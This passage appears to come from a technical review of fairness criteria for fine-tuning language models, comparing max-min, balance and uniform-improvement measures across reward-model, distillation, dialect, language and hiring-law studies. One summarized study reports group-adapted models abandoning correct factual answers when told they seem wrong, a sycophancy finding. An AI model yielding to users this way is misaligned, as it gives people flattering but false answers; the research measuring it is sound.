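2. Continue training copies of it on each minority group's data, which produces a specialist for that group.
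3. Start from a minority specialist and train it to match, for each comparison, the reward difference given by the specialist for that user's group. The model trained on everyone serves as the majority's specialist.

The final model's input has no group label, but it includes a user code and some of the user's past choices. The model can therefore often infer whose preferences to follow, which makes the conflict between groups milder than with anonymous prompts.

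In the Personal-LLM dataset, the minority is the 15% of users whose preferences are least common. In DSP, the minority is three preference types with 5% of users each. The table gives the accuracy of the reward models.

| Model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Personalised model, all data | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
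| Extra weight on minority data | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Minority specialist | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

PAFO improved accuracy for both groups on both datasets compared with the personalised model it builds on. It also gave the minority the highest accuracy of any single model that did not sacrifice the majority's accuracy. However, most of the minority's improvement over the ordinary reward model came from personalisation. On DSP, personalisation raised the minority's accuracy by 38 points, and PAFO added another 5.

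The balance criterion ranks the methods differently on DSP. Giving extra weight to minority data left a gap of 3.7 points between the groups, compared with 4.2 for PAFO. But PAFO was more accurate for both groups, so choosing the method with the smaller gap would mean levelling down.

The minority specialist provides an estimate of the most the minority could gain over the personalised model. PAFO achieved 29% of that gain on Personal-LLM and 37% on DSP. The same fraction cannot be calculated for the majority because the personalised model is both the starting point and the majority specialist, so the estimated possible gain is zero. PAFO still outperformed the personalised model for the majority, which shows that this specialist was not the best achievable model for that group.

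The distillation stage behaves somewhat like minimax regret. Zhao and colleagues show that it weights a comparison by how far the student falls short of the specialist. If the specialist gives the preferred response a probability of 90% and the student gives it 60%, the weight is 0.75. If the student gives it 85%, the weight is 0.33. They state that a group's average weight cannot be negative, but if the student gives it 95%, the weight on this comparison is −1. The average therefore turns negative if the student overtakes the specialist often enough. Distillation would then worsen that group's results, although the ordinary preference loss, which they keep in the objective, counteracts this.

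These results are for reward models, which Zhao and colleagues did not use to fine-tune a policy. The DSP minority figure of 74.5% is an average over three preference types, so the figure for the worst-served type may be lower.

### Combining rewards in federated training

In federated training, each group keeps its own preference data and sends only results to a central server. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) compares three ways of combining the groups' rewards in this setting. The server's model predicts how people answer survey questions, and each group returns a reward for how closely the prediction matches its opinions. One method averages the rewards, another uses only the lowest, and the third, APPA, gives more weight to groups whose past rewards were low.

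APPA keeps a running average of each group's reward, $h_g$, and sets the weights in proportion to $e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}$. Two groups with running averages of 0.8 and 0.7 get weights of 27% and 73%. Once the groups' rewards differ, on average across questions, by less than about 10% of their mean, the method returns to a plain average.

On a survey covering many countries, APPA had the highest average and the highest minimum score on all three models tested, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B. On Gemma-2-2B, the average was 0.861 and the lowest country's score was 0.843, where 1 is a perfect match. The method that used only the lowest reward did better in a few other tests. On a survey of US demographic groups, its average with Qwen3-0.6B was 0.823, compared with 0.780 for APPA. When Llama-3.2-3B ranked the answers to the same survey, this method raised the lowest group's score from 0.285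 to 0.294 but lowered the average from 0.499 to 0.434.

A method that maximises the minimum across groups should have the highest minimum. When it doesn't, as is usually the case, the training is more likely at fault than the criterion. One possible cause is that the formula combines the groups' rewards separately for each answer. Suppose one model gives two groups rewards of (1, 0) on the first question and (0, 1) on the second, while another gives (0.4, 0.4) on both. Taking the minimum for each answer favours the second model, 0.4 to 0. But both groups average 0.5 under the first model, so max-min over group averages would choose the first.

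The comparison with plain averaging also changes both the aggregation formula and the scale of the reward. If ten groups with equal weights all have a reward of 0.8, the average is 0.8, but APPA's formula gives 0.08. Unless the training code rescales rewards, the KL penalty counts ten times as much relative to the reward under APPA's formula.

APPA came close to uniform improvement, although that was not its objective. On Gemma-2-2B, the scores of eight selected countries rose by 0.19 to 0.21 over the original model, reaching 0.88 or 0.89. If every country's best possible score is 1, each achieved between 61% and 66% of its possible gain. Srewa and colleagues did not train a separate model for each country, so the best possible scores may be lower. Both training and testing relied on another model's predictions of each group's opinions.

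### Clinical models and the choice of fairness measure

Dai and colleagues tested EQPO on seven medical image datasets. EQPO strengthens the learning signal from small or low-scoring groups. They fine-tuned QoQ-Med3-8B and MedGemma-4B on all seven datasets at once, with patients grouped by age and sex. The baselines included plain GRPO and GRPO with group DRO. The table gives gaps between groups, in percentage points, followed by averages. Precision is the share of positive diagnoses that are correct, and F1 combines precision and recall.

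| Measure | QoQ-Med3: GRPO | Group DRO | EQPO | MedGemma: GRPO | Group DRO | EQPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision gap | 16.63 | 25.24 | 22.66 | 22.42 | 16.04 | 11.67 |
| Recall gap | 10.38 | 7.00 | 5.49 | 6.48 | 7.37 | 6.66 |
| False-alarm gap | 8.47 | 6.05 | 5.24 | 4.82 | 4.99 | 5.33 |
| Accuracy gap | 10.05 | 11.17 | 9.28 | 8.55 | 8.96 | 8.46 |
| F1 gap | 9.18 | 9.56 | 5.26 | 7.95 | 8.71 | 7.21 |
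| Average accuracy | 76.62 | 77.43 | 78.66 | 80.02 | 81.19 | 81.83 |
| Average F1 | 30.08 | 27.64 | 30.20 | 31.23 | 32.71 | 32.18 |

On QoQ-Med3, EQPO has the smallest gap on every measure except precision, where plain GRPO's gap is much smaller. On MedGemma, EQPO has the smallest precision gap but the largest false-alarm gap, and plain GRPO has the smallest gaps in both recall and false alarms. A developer who cares about group differences in missed illness would therefore choose EQPO for QoQ-Med3 and plain GRPO for MedGemma, though the recall gaps on MedGemma differ by only 0.18 points.

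The accuracy and F1 gaps conflicted even more sharply for a version of EQPO that had to infer the groups. On MedGemma, this version had the smallest accuracy gap of all the methods, 7.21 points, but its F1 gap of 10.67 points was wider than plain GRPO's.

Group DRO never had the smallest gap between groups, and it widened the accuracy and F1 gaps on both models compared with plain GRPO. These results are weak evidence against Group DRO, because the max-min criterion is meant to raise the lowest group's score rather than narrow gaps. The main comparison does not report that score.

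Dai and colleagues compare groups one by one on MedGemma. EQPO improved F1 over plain GRPO for 25 of 33 groups, and the other eight had the same or lower F1. Because the GRPO model was also fine-tuned, this comparison cannot show whether those eight groups gained or lost relative to the model before fine-tuning.

### Group DRO for reasoning

In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) grouped mathematics questions by difficulty, measured by how often the model had recently found at least one right answer in eight attempts. Questions change groups as the model improves, so the worst group is a changing set of unsolved problems, not a fixed population with a claim to better service.

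The first method gives more weight to bins with a high average loss. It matters that this is the average and not the total, because bins differ in size. If 900 easy questions have a loss of 0.1 each and 50 hard ones have a loss of 1 each, the easy bin has the larger total, 90 against 50, although its questions need less work. The second method keeps the weights equal and gives some bins more attempts per question. In theory, the best number of attempts is proportional to the square root of the variance in a bin's learning signal. If two equally common bins have variances of 1 and 9 and the budget averages four attempts per question, the first bin should get two attempts per question and the second six.

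The baseline was plain GRPO on three sizes of Qwen3. The table gives the share of test questions answered correctly at least once in eight attempts.

| Model | GRPO | Reweighted bins | Reallocated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

Both methods also raised average accuracy on all six benchmarks at every model size, but the gains varied widely. On Qwen3-1.7B, reweighting added 12.6 points on MATH 500 and 0.05 on Minerva. Each figure comes from a run's best checkpoint. In a separate test on the MATH dataset, accuracy for the worst group was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a simpler version of group DRO, and 39.6% with the new version. The simpler version ended up concentrating its weights on about 12 groups, while the new version kept them spread over about 24.

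It is unclear how much max-min contributes to these gains. Panaganti and colleagues set the weights from the GRPO loss, which Ramesh and colleagues consider unreliable for this purpose because it can be the same for solved and failed questions. The heaviest weights also went to bins 6 to 8, which by the stated definition hold questions the model solves 60% to 90% of the time, far from the hardest. However, one figure caption describes bin 0 as the solved bin. The method may work mainly by training on questions the model can almost solve. The results give benchmark scores only after training, so readers cannot calculate achieved fractions.

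### Noise in choosing the worst group

Max-min training acts on measured losses, and the group with the highest measured loss may not have the highest true loss. If two groups' true losses differ by one standard deviation of the noise in each measurement, normally distributed noise reverses their order 24% of the time. The highest measured loss also overestimates the highest true loss on average. For three groups with the same true loss, the overestimate averages 0.85 standard deviations.

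Chen, Lin and colleagues (November 2026) studied this experimentally in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*. Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. Their student, SmolLM3-3B, had three teachers, one each for mathematics, code and instruction following. The student generated its own responses, and the loss for each domain was the KL divergence between the student's next-token probabilities and those of the domain's teacher on these responses.

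Given these raw losses, plain group DRO eventually put the whole training budget on code. KL values from different teachers differ in scale, so a high value does not mean the student is doing badly. Instruction following received almost no weight, even though it had slipped furthest from its own best level.

Dividing each loss by its value early in training removes the difference in scale. In a separate run with this correction, the worst domain still changed 52 times in 145 steps. Excluding a burst of extreme values, the gap between the worst domain and the next worst was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise in 54% of steps, so much of the switching was probably due to chance.

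The burst caused a different problem. Within a dozen steps, the loss for code rose to about 30 times its typical level. Its weight rose from 0.30 to 0.56 and stayed high until the end of training, even after code was no longer the worst domain. Because the weights accumulate past losses, the effect of a spike never fades. With a step size of 0.03, one reading at 30 times the initial loss multiplies a domain's weight by $e^{0.9} \approx 2.5$, which moves it from 0.30 to about 0.51 after rescaling.

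Over $T$ steps, the effect of ordinary noise on the logarithm of the weights grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$, while the effect of a lasting difference between groups grows with $T$. In a long training run, Group DRO can therefore find the worst group if the same group stays worst. It is much less likely to do so in a 150-step run where the ranking of the domains keeps changing.

Several methods reduce the noise by smoothing. APPA's running average keeps 80% of its previous value at each step, which cuts the standard deviation of independent noise to a third. Smoothing also delays the response to real changes.

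Chen and colleagues combined smoothing with two other protections. They limited each new loss to between 0.61 and 1.65 times the median of the last five, so that a lasting change would still have an effect but a single extreme value would have little. They also held the domain shares closer to equal when the measured differences were small compared with the noise. When they replayed the decisions on recorded losses without this second protection, the shares swung between 0.15 and 0.65 even when the domains differed by less than one standard deviation. Adding it kept the shares between 0.17 and 0.40.

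In another test, Chen and colleagues corrupted the code teacher partway through training, which inflated its KL signal about 2.5 times. Their method, RDS-MOPD, kept the code share within 0.011 of its normal value on average. D³-MOPD, an earlier method that favours the domains making the fastest progress, cut the code share to 0.179 and moved nearly all of the difference to mathematics. RDS-MOPD ended with lower loss in both domains.

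### Regression from a domain's own best level

The method by Chen and colleagues also changes what counts as the worst domain. For each domain $d$ it takes the smoothed loss $\ell_d$ and the lowest value that loss has reached so far, $\ell_d^{\text{best}}$, and computes

$$h_d = \min\!\left(\log\frac{\ell_d}{\ell_d^{\text{best}}},\ \log 2\right).$$

The domain with the largest $h_d$ is the one whose loss has risen furthest above its own best. The method starts from shares based on recent progress and the remaining loss, multiplies each by $e^{h_d}$ and rescales. If three domains start with a third each and one has a loss 1.5 times its best, that domain's share rises to 43%. The cap lets a domain's share at most double relative to the others, so in this example it could not exceed 50%.

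Measuring each domain against its own best loss so far differs from measuring improvement over a fixed reference policy because the baseline becomes stricter as training succeeds. Suppose domains A and B both start with a loss of 1.0. A's loss falls to 0.4 and then rises to 0.6, while B's falls to 0.95 and stays there. Relative to the start, A has improved by 40% and B by 5%, so uniform improvement would direct training to B if both could reach the same loss. Relative to their best losses, only A has gotten worse, so the new rule gives A extra weight.

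The rule protects gains that a domain has already made. If no domain's loss ever rose above its lowest value so far, no domain would end up worse than it started, and the no-harm condition would hold for these losses. But a domain that never improves has no gains to protect, and it may also get little help from the progress-based shares, which favour domains whose loss is still falling.

Noise affects this measure too, because the lowest of many noisy values tends to be too low. A single batch with an unusually low loss can make a domain appear to get worse afterwards when its true loss has not changed. Smoothing and the limits on extreme values reduce this problem but do not remove it.

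The published results cover two benchmarks per domain, and the table averages the two. It also lists the lowest achieved fraction, on a scale where 0 is the student's score before distillation and 1 is each teacher's score.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Lowest achieved fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 15.1% | 15.7% | 42.7% | 0% |
| The three teachers | 24.4% | 22.5% | 48.0% | 100% |
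| Fixed domain shares | 23.3% | 21.4% | 46.7% | 76% |
| Open-MOPD | 24.7% | 22.4% | 49.0% | 99% |
| D³-MOPD | 24.8% | 22.6% | 48.8% | 102% |
| Group DRO | 24.3% | 22.7% | 48.7% | 99% |
| RDS-MOPD | 26.4% | 23.4% | 48.9% | 114% |

Open-MOPD, another adaptive method, gives more influence to domains where the student is further from its teacher. The fractions above 100% show that the student scored higher than its teachers, so the teachers' scores underestimate what was possible.

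RDS-MOPD has the highest minimum score and the highest minimum achieved fraction. Plain group DRO has the second-highest minimum score because it did slightly better than the other baselines on code, the lowest-scoring domain, but its mathematics score was lower than that of the other two adaptive baselines. The balance criterion would select fixed shares, which have the smallest gap between the highest and lowest domains, 25.4 points against 25.5 for RDS-MOPD when computed from unrounded scores. This is a strange choice because fixed shares have the lowest score of the five distilled models in every domain. Equal scores are also not an obvious goal when the tests differ in difficulty.

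The results do not show that redefining the worst domain caused the improvement. Without that part of the method, a single run scored 0.1 to 0.5 points lower on five benchmarks and 1.0 point higher on the sixth, an instruction-following test. Most of these changes are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Removing the protection against noise lowered scores more, including by 1.3 points on one mathematics benchmark and 0.9 on one code benchmark. The comparison with plain group DRO is also partly confounded, because that baseline sampled the domains in fixed proportions and reweighted their losses, while RDS-MOPD changed how many prompts each domain supplied.

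### One model under more than one criterion

None of these studies trained the same language model under each of the three criteria and compared the results. The figures from Chen and colleagues allow a comparison after the fact, but none of their models was trained for balance or for equal achieved fractions. *Multi-Task GRPO* comes closest, because changing its setting $\lambda$ shifts the same method between max-min and more even progress.

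Their derivation also begins with balance. They maximise average reward on condition that no two tasks differ by more than $\varepsilon$. As with other constraints on a gap, the exact solution can put negative weight on the better task. They allow only weights of zero or more, which changes the objective. For two tasks with rewards $J_1$ and $J_2$, it becomes the smaller of two quantities:

$$\min\left(\frac{J_1+J_2}{2},\ \ \min(J_1,J_2)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right).$$

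With rewards of 80 and 60 and a tolerance of 10, the objective is 65, and it stays at 65 if the first task's reward rises to 90 or falls to 70. So the objective is the average when the gap between the rewards is within the tolerance, and max-min when the gap is larger. Lowering the higher reward never increases the objective.

The questions that update the model also have to match the task weights. Questions that give GRPO no learning signal are much more common in ARC than in Zebra puzzles. Suppose each task supplies 100 questions, but 80 of the ARC questions and 20 of the Zebra questions give no signal. ARC then contributes 20% of the useful questions instead of half. Ramesh and colleagues therefore draw extra questions from tasks where many give no signal, until the useful questions match the intended weights or they reach a set limit.

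In the largest comparison, Qwen-2.5-3B was trained on nine tasks, consisting of easy, medium and hard versions of the three puzzles. At $\lambda = 1.2$, close to max-min, accuracy on the worst task was 46.3%, which was 16 points higher than with GRPO and 6 points higher than with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that replaces questions that give no learning signal. As $\lambda$ increased, accuracy on the worst task rose steadily and average accuracy fell.

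At $\lambda = 0.1$, the worst task did less well, but the average relative change was the highest. This measure is the percentage change in each task's accuracy relative to DAPO, averaged over the tasks. It gives more weight to gains on hard tasks. If one task falls from 80% to 70% and another rises from 20% to 25%, the relative changes are −12.5% and +25%, so the average relative change is +6.25% even though average accuracy falls by 2.5 points. In the experiment, low values of $\lambda$ reduced accuracy on the easy tasks relative to DAPO and increased it on the hard ones.

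This model therefore shows a trade-off between performance on the worst task and relative progress. The result does not test uniform improvement, because the measure averages the gains and computes them relative to DAPO instead of the reference policy. A full comparison would need each task's accuracy before fine-tuning and the accuracy of a model trained on that task alone. The nine-task experiment includes models trained on the puzzle families one after another, but these tended to forget earlier families, so their final scores cannot be used as the best achievable accuracy on each task.

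## Group gaps in models trained without a group criterion

Ordinary fine-tuning sets no requirement for the worst group's performance, the gap between groups, or equal progress across groups, so any change in these is a by-product. Some evaluations of such training compare each group's scores before and after, which shows which groups gained and which lost.

### Thirteen groups with equal training

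In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, the researchers adapted four open models (Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B) to the opinions of 13 US demographic groups. The groups lie on five axes: political leaning, gender, education, income and marital status. The main experiment had four steps:

1. Take 1,330 questions from Pew opinion surveys. Use a language model to rewrite each one as something a person might casually ask a chatbot, and to write replies that argue for each answer option.
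2. Set aside a fifth of the questions for testing.
3. For each group, build comparisons in which the preferred reply argues for the group's most common answer and the rejected reply for a different one. Leave out questions on which all the groups of an axis give the same most common answer.
4. Use DPO to train a separate adapter for each group. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters added to a frozen model.

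Groups on the same axis had the same training questions and the same number of comparisons, which ranged from 13,500 for each gender to 28,170 for each political group. A group's score is the share of about 265 test questions on which the model's preferred answer matches the group's most common answer. The table shows scores averaged over the four models, with gaps in percentage points.

| Axis and groups | Before (%) | After DPO (%) | Gap before | Gap after |
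|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics: Democrat, Republican | 40.5, 34.9 | 53.4, 41.7 | 5.6 | 11.7 |
| Gender: male, female | 40.8, 39.0 | 43.6, 48.2 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Education: high school or less, some college, college degree | 39.1, 41.2, 40.1 | 45.5, 48.4, 47.8 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Income: low, middle, high | 40.5, 40.6, 39.8 | 49.4, 47.4, 46.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Marital status: married or partnered, previously married, never married | 40.0, 40.0, 40.3 | 44.9, 46.4, 49.1 | 0.3 | 4.2 |

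Scores rose for all 13 groups, so the no-harm condition held. The lowest score on each axis also rose, so the models improved by the max-min criterion. But the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened on all five axes, so the models got worse by the balanced criterion.

The researchers resampled the test questions 1,000 times to check whether the groups' gains differed. Democrats gained more than Republicans, women more than men, and people who had never married more than those with a partner, with 95% intervals that exclude zero. The differences by education and income could be due to chance. The researchers therefore treat the widening as established for party, gender and marital status. However, the test measures the difference in gains, which for gender is larger than the change in the gap. Women gained about 6 points more than men, but they started behind, so part of that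 difference closed the original gap and the final gap is less than 3 points wider.

Each score after training comes from a different model. The Republican and Democratic adapters did not share parameters or training time, so competition within a model cannot explain the result. The same amount of training moved some groups' scores further than others. The researchers list possible reasons, such as how far a group's answers were from the original model's and how much its members disagreed, but tested none of them. They also caution that unequal gains are not in themselves unfair.

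Han and colleagues also use separate models to estimate the best score each group could reach. By that method, the possible gain was 12.9 points for Democrats and 2.8 for men. These estimates are rough, because another training method sometimes did better than DPO, but they suggest that uniform improvement would not have closed the political gap. A shared model that gave both parties half of their possible gain would widen that gap from 5.6 points to 8.7.

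Some evidence suggests that a shared model would face a conflict between groups. On questions where two groups on the same axis have different most common answers, the original models chose a given group's answer 29.1% of the time. Adapting a model to that group raised this to 40.6%, and adapting it to another group lowered it to 28.0%.

Dedicated training did not guarantee an improvement either. Supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the preferred replies without using the rejected ones, raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 42.1% to 44.1%, but the scores of men, high earners and married people fell, with men losing 3.8 points. Even under DPO, men gained only 0.7 points on that model, which is about two test questions.

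The adapted models also differed in ways that opinion match does not measure. The researchers asked each model factual questions and then told it that its answer seemed wrong. The Republican-adapted version of Llama-3.1-8B switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on 25.3% of the questions, and the Democrat-adapted version did so on 18.5%. For the other three models, the Republican-adapted version also switched more often, by 1 to 2.4 percentage points. The researchers trained each adapter only once, so agreement across the four models is the main evidence that these patterns would recur.

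### Gaps in existing reward models

A reward model can introduce a gap before anyone trains a policy on it. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, tested nine published reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They used PRISM, a dataset in which more than 1,500 people from many countries rated chatbot responses in their own conversations. A reward model's score for a group is the share of response pairs that it ranks as the group's members did.

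The gap between the best- and worst-served groups was largest for religion, at 7.8 to 16.1 points depending on the model. It was 4.2 to 11.1 points for English proficiency, 2.7 to 8.1 for location and 0.8 to 5.6 for gender.

Part of the difference between the religion and gender gaps may come from the number of groups. If a model serves ten groups equally well and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the largest measured gap averages about 6 points, compared with a little over 2 points for two groups. One of the nine models had a religion gap of 10.1 points that was not statistically significant. Readers can use the gaps to check the balanced criterion but not the max-min criterion.

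Li and colleagues also tried to reduce group gaps in two reward models by training them to give equal rewards to answers written from different groups' perspectives. In the larger model, the average gap fell from 5.5 points to 3.1, but accuracy on a standard test of chat responses fell from 91.6% to 81.8%. Their fairness term can lower accuracy because a model that gives every response the same reward satisfies it perfectly. They add that agreement may decline slightly for some well-served groups, which would be levelling down if no other group benefited.

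In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) test reward models on groups that each have their own prompts. The groups are eight academic fields, such as physics and economics, with 2,000 papers each. Each prompt asks for an abstract for a paper with a given title, and the response is the paper's actual abstract. They argue that if the abstracts are equally good in every field, a fair reward model should give each field the same average reward. None of the eight models they tested did, and in every model the average rewards differed by more than chance would explain for at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields.

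To compare models with different reward scales, the study divided the largest gap between fields by each model's average reward. The positive results ranged from 10% for ArmoRM-Llama3-8B to 263% for a 13-billion-parameter Tulu model. These percentages mean little, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. If two fields average 1 and 2, the gap is 67% of the mean, but adding 10 to every reward shrinks it to 9%. One model has a gap of −112% because its average reward is negative.

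The benchmark also compares rewards across prompts, but fine-tuning does not depend on those differences. If a reward model scored every physics abstract two points lower, the optimal policy would be the same, because $Z(x)$ absorbs any constant added to a prompt's rewards. The gaps are therefore a reason to look more closely at how these models rank competing answers within each field, but they do not show that physicists would get a worse chatbot.

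*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) avoided this problem by comparing answers to the same question. Elle converted seven reward models' scores for survey options into probabilities and measured how closely these matched the answers of 60 US groups. The choice of model affected the match more than the choice of group did. But the models ranked the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, and best matched people in the American South with less formal education. Replacing one of these reward models with another could therefore improve the match for every group and still leave the same groups with the worst match. A reader can use the match scores to check max-min and balance, but not improvement.

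In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for texts in African American Language than for texts in White Mainstream English.

### The same problems in two dialects

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) tested eight released models on about 1,200 reasoning problems, each written in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The correct answers are the same in both versions, so the two groups of users want the same thing from the model. All eight models did worse on the AAVE version. The table shows results for four of them when using step-by-step reasoning.

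| Model | Standard English | AAVE | Gap in points | Extra errors in AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 | 35% |
| Qwen 3, larger model | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 | 57% |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 | 8% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 | 13% |

These figures are enough to apply two of the criteria. Max-min favours GPT-5.5, though its lead over the larger Qwen model is only 0.1 points. Balance favours the small Qwen model, which is at least 8 points worse than GPT-5.5 in both dialects. A buyer who compared only the gaps would therefore choose a worse model, which is levelling down. The ranking by gap also depends on the unit, because Llama has the largest gap in points but a much smaller relative increase in errors than GPT-5.5.

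Uniform improvement cannot be assessed here because the table has no scores from before fine-tuning. Elle measured how well nine smaller base models, not yet fine-tuned, predicted the text of the problems. All nine had a higher loss on the AAVE version, by 0.56 on average, so at least some of the disparity arises in pretraining. But this loss measures prediction of the problem's wording, so comparing it with accuracy after fine-tuning would not show whether fine-tuning helped one dialect more.

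### Languages before and after post-training

For languages, researchers have measured the same score before and after. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested released models from six families in 101 languages. Each test item is a pair of sentences that differ in one word form, such as "the points system acts" and "the points system act". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. They compared each base model with its post-trained version, the one that developers have fine-tuned to follow instructions and human preferences. The averages for the largest model in each family were:

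| Amount of web text in the language | Base | Post-trained | Points lost | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none (36 languages) | 65.3% | 62.5% | 2.8 | 18% |
| Moderate (20) | 83.2% | 79.0% | 4.2 | 13% |
| Large (38) | 93.9% | 89.9% | 3.9 | 9% |
| Very large (7) | 97.9% | 94.5% | 3.3 | 7% |

This is close to the reverse of the 13-group result. Every tier's score fell in all six families, so post-training failed the no-harm condition and lowered the minimum. The gap between the top and bottom tiers still narrowed slightly, from 32.5 points to 32.0. Most of the narrowing came from TinyAya, a small model designed for multilingual use, whose score fell by 4.4 points in the best-served languages and by 0.3 in the worst-served. Measured against chance, however, the languages with the least text lost the most.

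Two of the families also allow a comparison between releases. The next table compares the post-trained versions of Qwen 3 (30B) and Qwen 3.5 (35B).

| Amount of web text | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 61.6% | 65.6% | 4.0 | 11% |
| Moderate | 78.0% | 85.0% | 7.0 | 32% |
| Large | 90.9% | 94.4% | 3.5 | 38% |
| Very large | 94.7% | 97.0% | 2.3 | 43% |

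With Qwen 3 as the reference, every tier improved, the minimum rose and the gap narrowed from 33.1 points to 31.3, so the change is an improvement under both max-min and balance. But if every language could in principle reach 100%, the last column is the achieved fraction, and by that measure the worst-served languages made about a quarter as much progress as the best-served. Nobody knows whether 100% is realistic for languages with almost no text, and a lower ceiling would make their fraction larger. In the Gemma family, by contrast, Gemma 4 (31B) scored lower than Gemma 3 (27B) in every tier after post-training, although Gemma 4's base model was better.

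Grammar may be unusually easy to damage, because post-training aims at other skills. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) tested Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models on mathematics and the use of software tools. Post-training in almost any language improved the results in all of them. Adding the test language to the training data raised mathematics results by a median of 8.4% over training in English alone.

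*PolyFact* (2026) gives before-and-after scores on factual questions in 12 languages for OLMo-2-7B, a single model that served all the groups. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy in every language, by 8.8 points in Spanish but only 0.5 in Bengali. The gap between the best and worst languages grew from 50.0 points to 51.2, so balance again got slightly worse even though no group lost accuracy. The figures let a reader check everything here except the achieved fraction, which also requires each language's best possible score.

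### Chosen groups, noisy tests and missing reference models

All of these gaps depend on how researchers define the groups. The 13-group study leaves out people who lean towards neither party, and it combines divorced, separated and widowed people into one group. If a model served widowed people badly, the combined group's average could hide it. The language tiers have the same weakness, since performance in one language can fall while its tier's average rises.

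Many of the differences are small compared with the test noise. A score near 45% on 265 questions has a standard error of about 3 points. Averaging over four models does not halve that error, because all four answered the same questions. Comparing groups on shared questions removes some of the noise, but the education gap in that study grew by only 0.8 points.

Faulty tests can also create gaps. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines how translation errors and evaluation details distort multilingual results. On a task that every model nearly solved in English, its first results in French showed a 17.6% loss for GPT-5 and a 15.2% loss for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For some models, the loss was larger in French than in Swahili or Telugu. French is one of the best-resourced languages, so a gap that large is a reason to check the test before attributing the gap to the model.

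The reference policy is often unavailable. Developers of closed models such as GPT-5.5 do not release the model that fine-tuning started from, so outsiders can check max-min and balance but not the no-harm condition. A released base model only partly solves this, because post-training usually has several stages and the reference for preference training is the model from the previous stage. Outsiders who compare the base and final models therefore cannot tell which stage helped or hurt a group.

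Base and post-trained models may also need different test formats. Chen and Jumelet scored base models on plain text and post-trained models on the same sentences inside their chat format, so the format may account for some of the measured loss. On this test, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 both did worse after post-training. When Chen and Jumelet instead asked the models which of two sentences was correct, the average over all languages rose after post-training, from 73.2% to 74.0% for Gemma 3 and from 54.5% to 57.3% for Llama 3.

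## What laws and evaluations hold a fine-tuned model to

A regulator or customer who wants a model to perform well for every group has to turn that wish into a test, and each kind of test favours one of the criteria:

- A floor sets a minimum score for every group. This is close to max-min, although max-min looks for the highest minimum that training can reach and a floor is a fixed number.
- A limit on the gap or ratio between groups tests for balance.
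- A no-regression rule forbids any group's score from falling below its score under the previous version. This is the no-harm condition, the weakest part of uniform improvement, since a model that has not improved at all passes.

### Four outcomes under three tests

In the worked example, group A starts at 80 and group B at 40, and B cannot go above 60. The table shows the results of one test of each kind for four of the possible training outcomes.

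| Outcome | Rule that selects it | Floor of 60 | Lower score at least 80% of higher | No regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (90, 50) | Average | Fails | Fails (56%) | Passes |
| (87.5, 55) | Equal achieved fraction | Fails | Fails (63%) | Passes |
| (85, 60) | Max-min, ties broken | Passes | Fails (71%) | Passes |
| (60, 60) | Exact equality | Passes | Passes (100%) | Fails |

None of these outcomes passes all three tests, and no other achievable model does either. With B at its limit of 60, A can score at most 75 and still pass the ratio test, 5 points below where it started. A regulator who combined the ratio test with a no-regression rule would therefore rule out every achievable model, including the one already in use. If B could reach 80, the outcome (80, 70) would pass all three tests.

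Whether an outcome passes depends as much on the threshold as on the kind of test. All four outcomes pass a floor of 50, and none passes a floor of 61.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical test in US law is the four-fifths rule for hiring and promotion. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. The EEOC enforces Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans employment discrimination. Agencies compare the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group with the highest group's rate, and generally treat a rate below 80% of the highest as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 70%, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule.

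A difference too small to cross the threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and one that crosses it may not count if it is based on only a few people. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how adverse impact law applies to selection tools that use AI.

This is a balance test, but of selection rates, like demographic parity, and not of accuracy. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and half of each group is qualified:

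| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people selected | 38 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Unqualified people selected | 2 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
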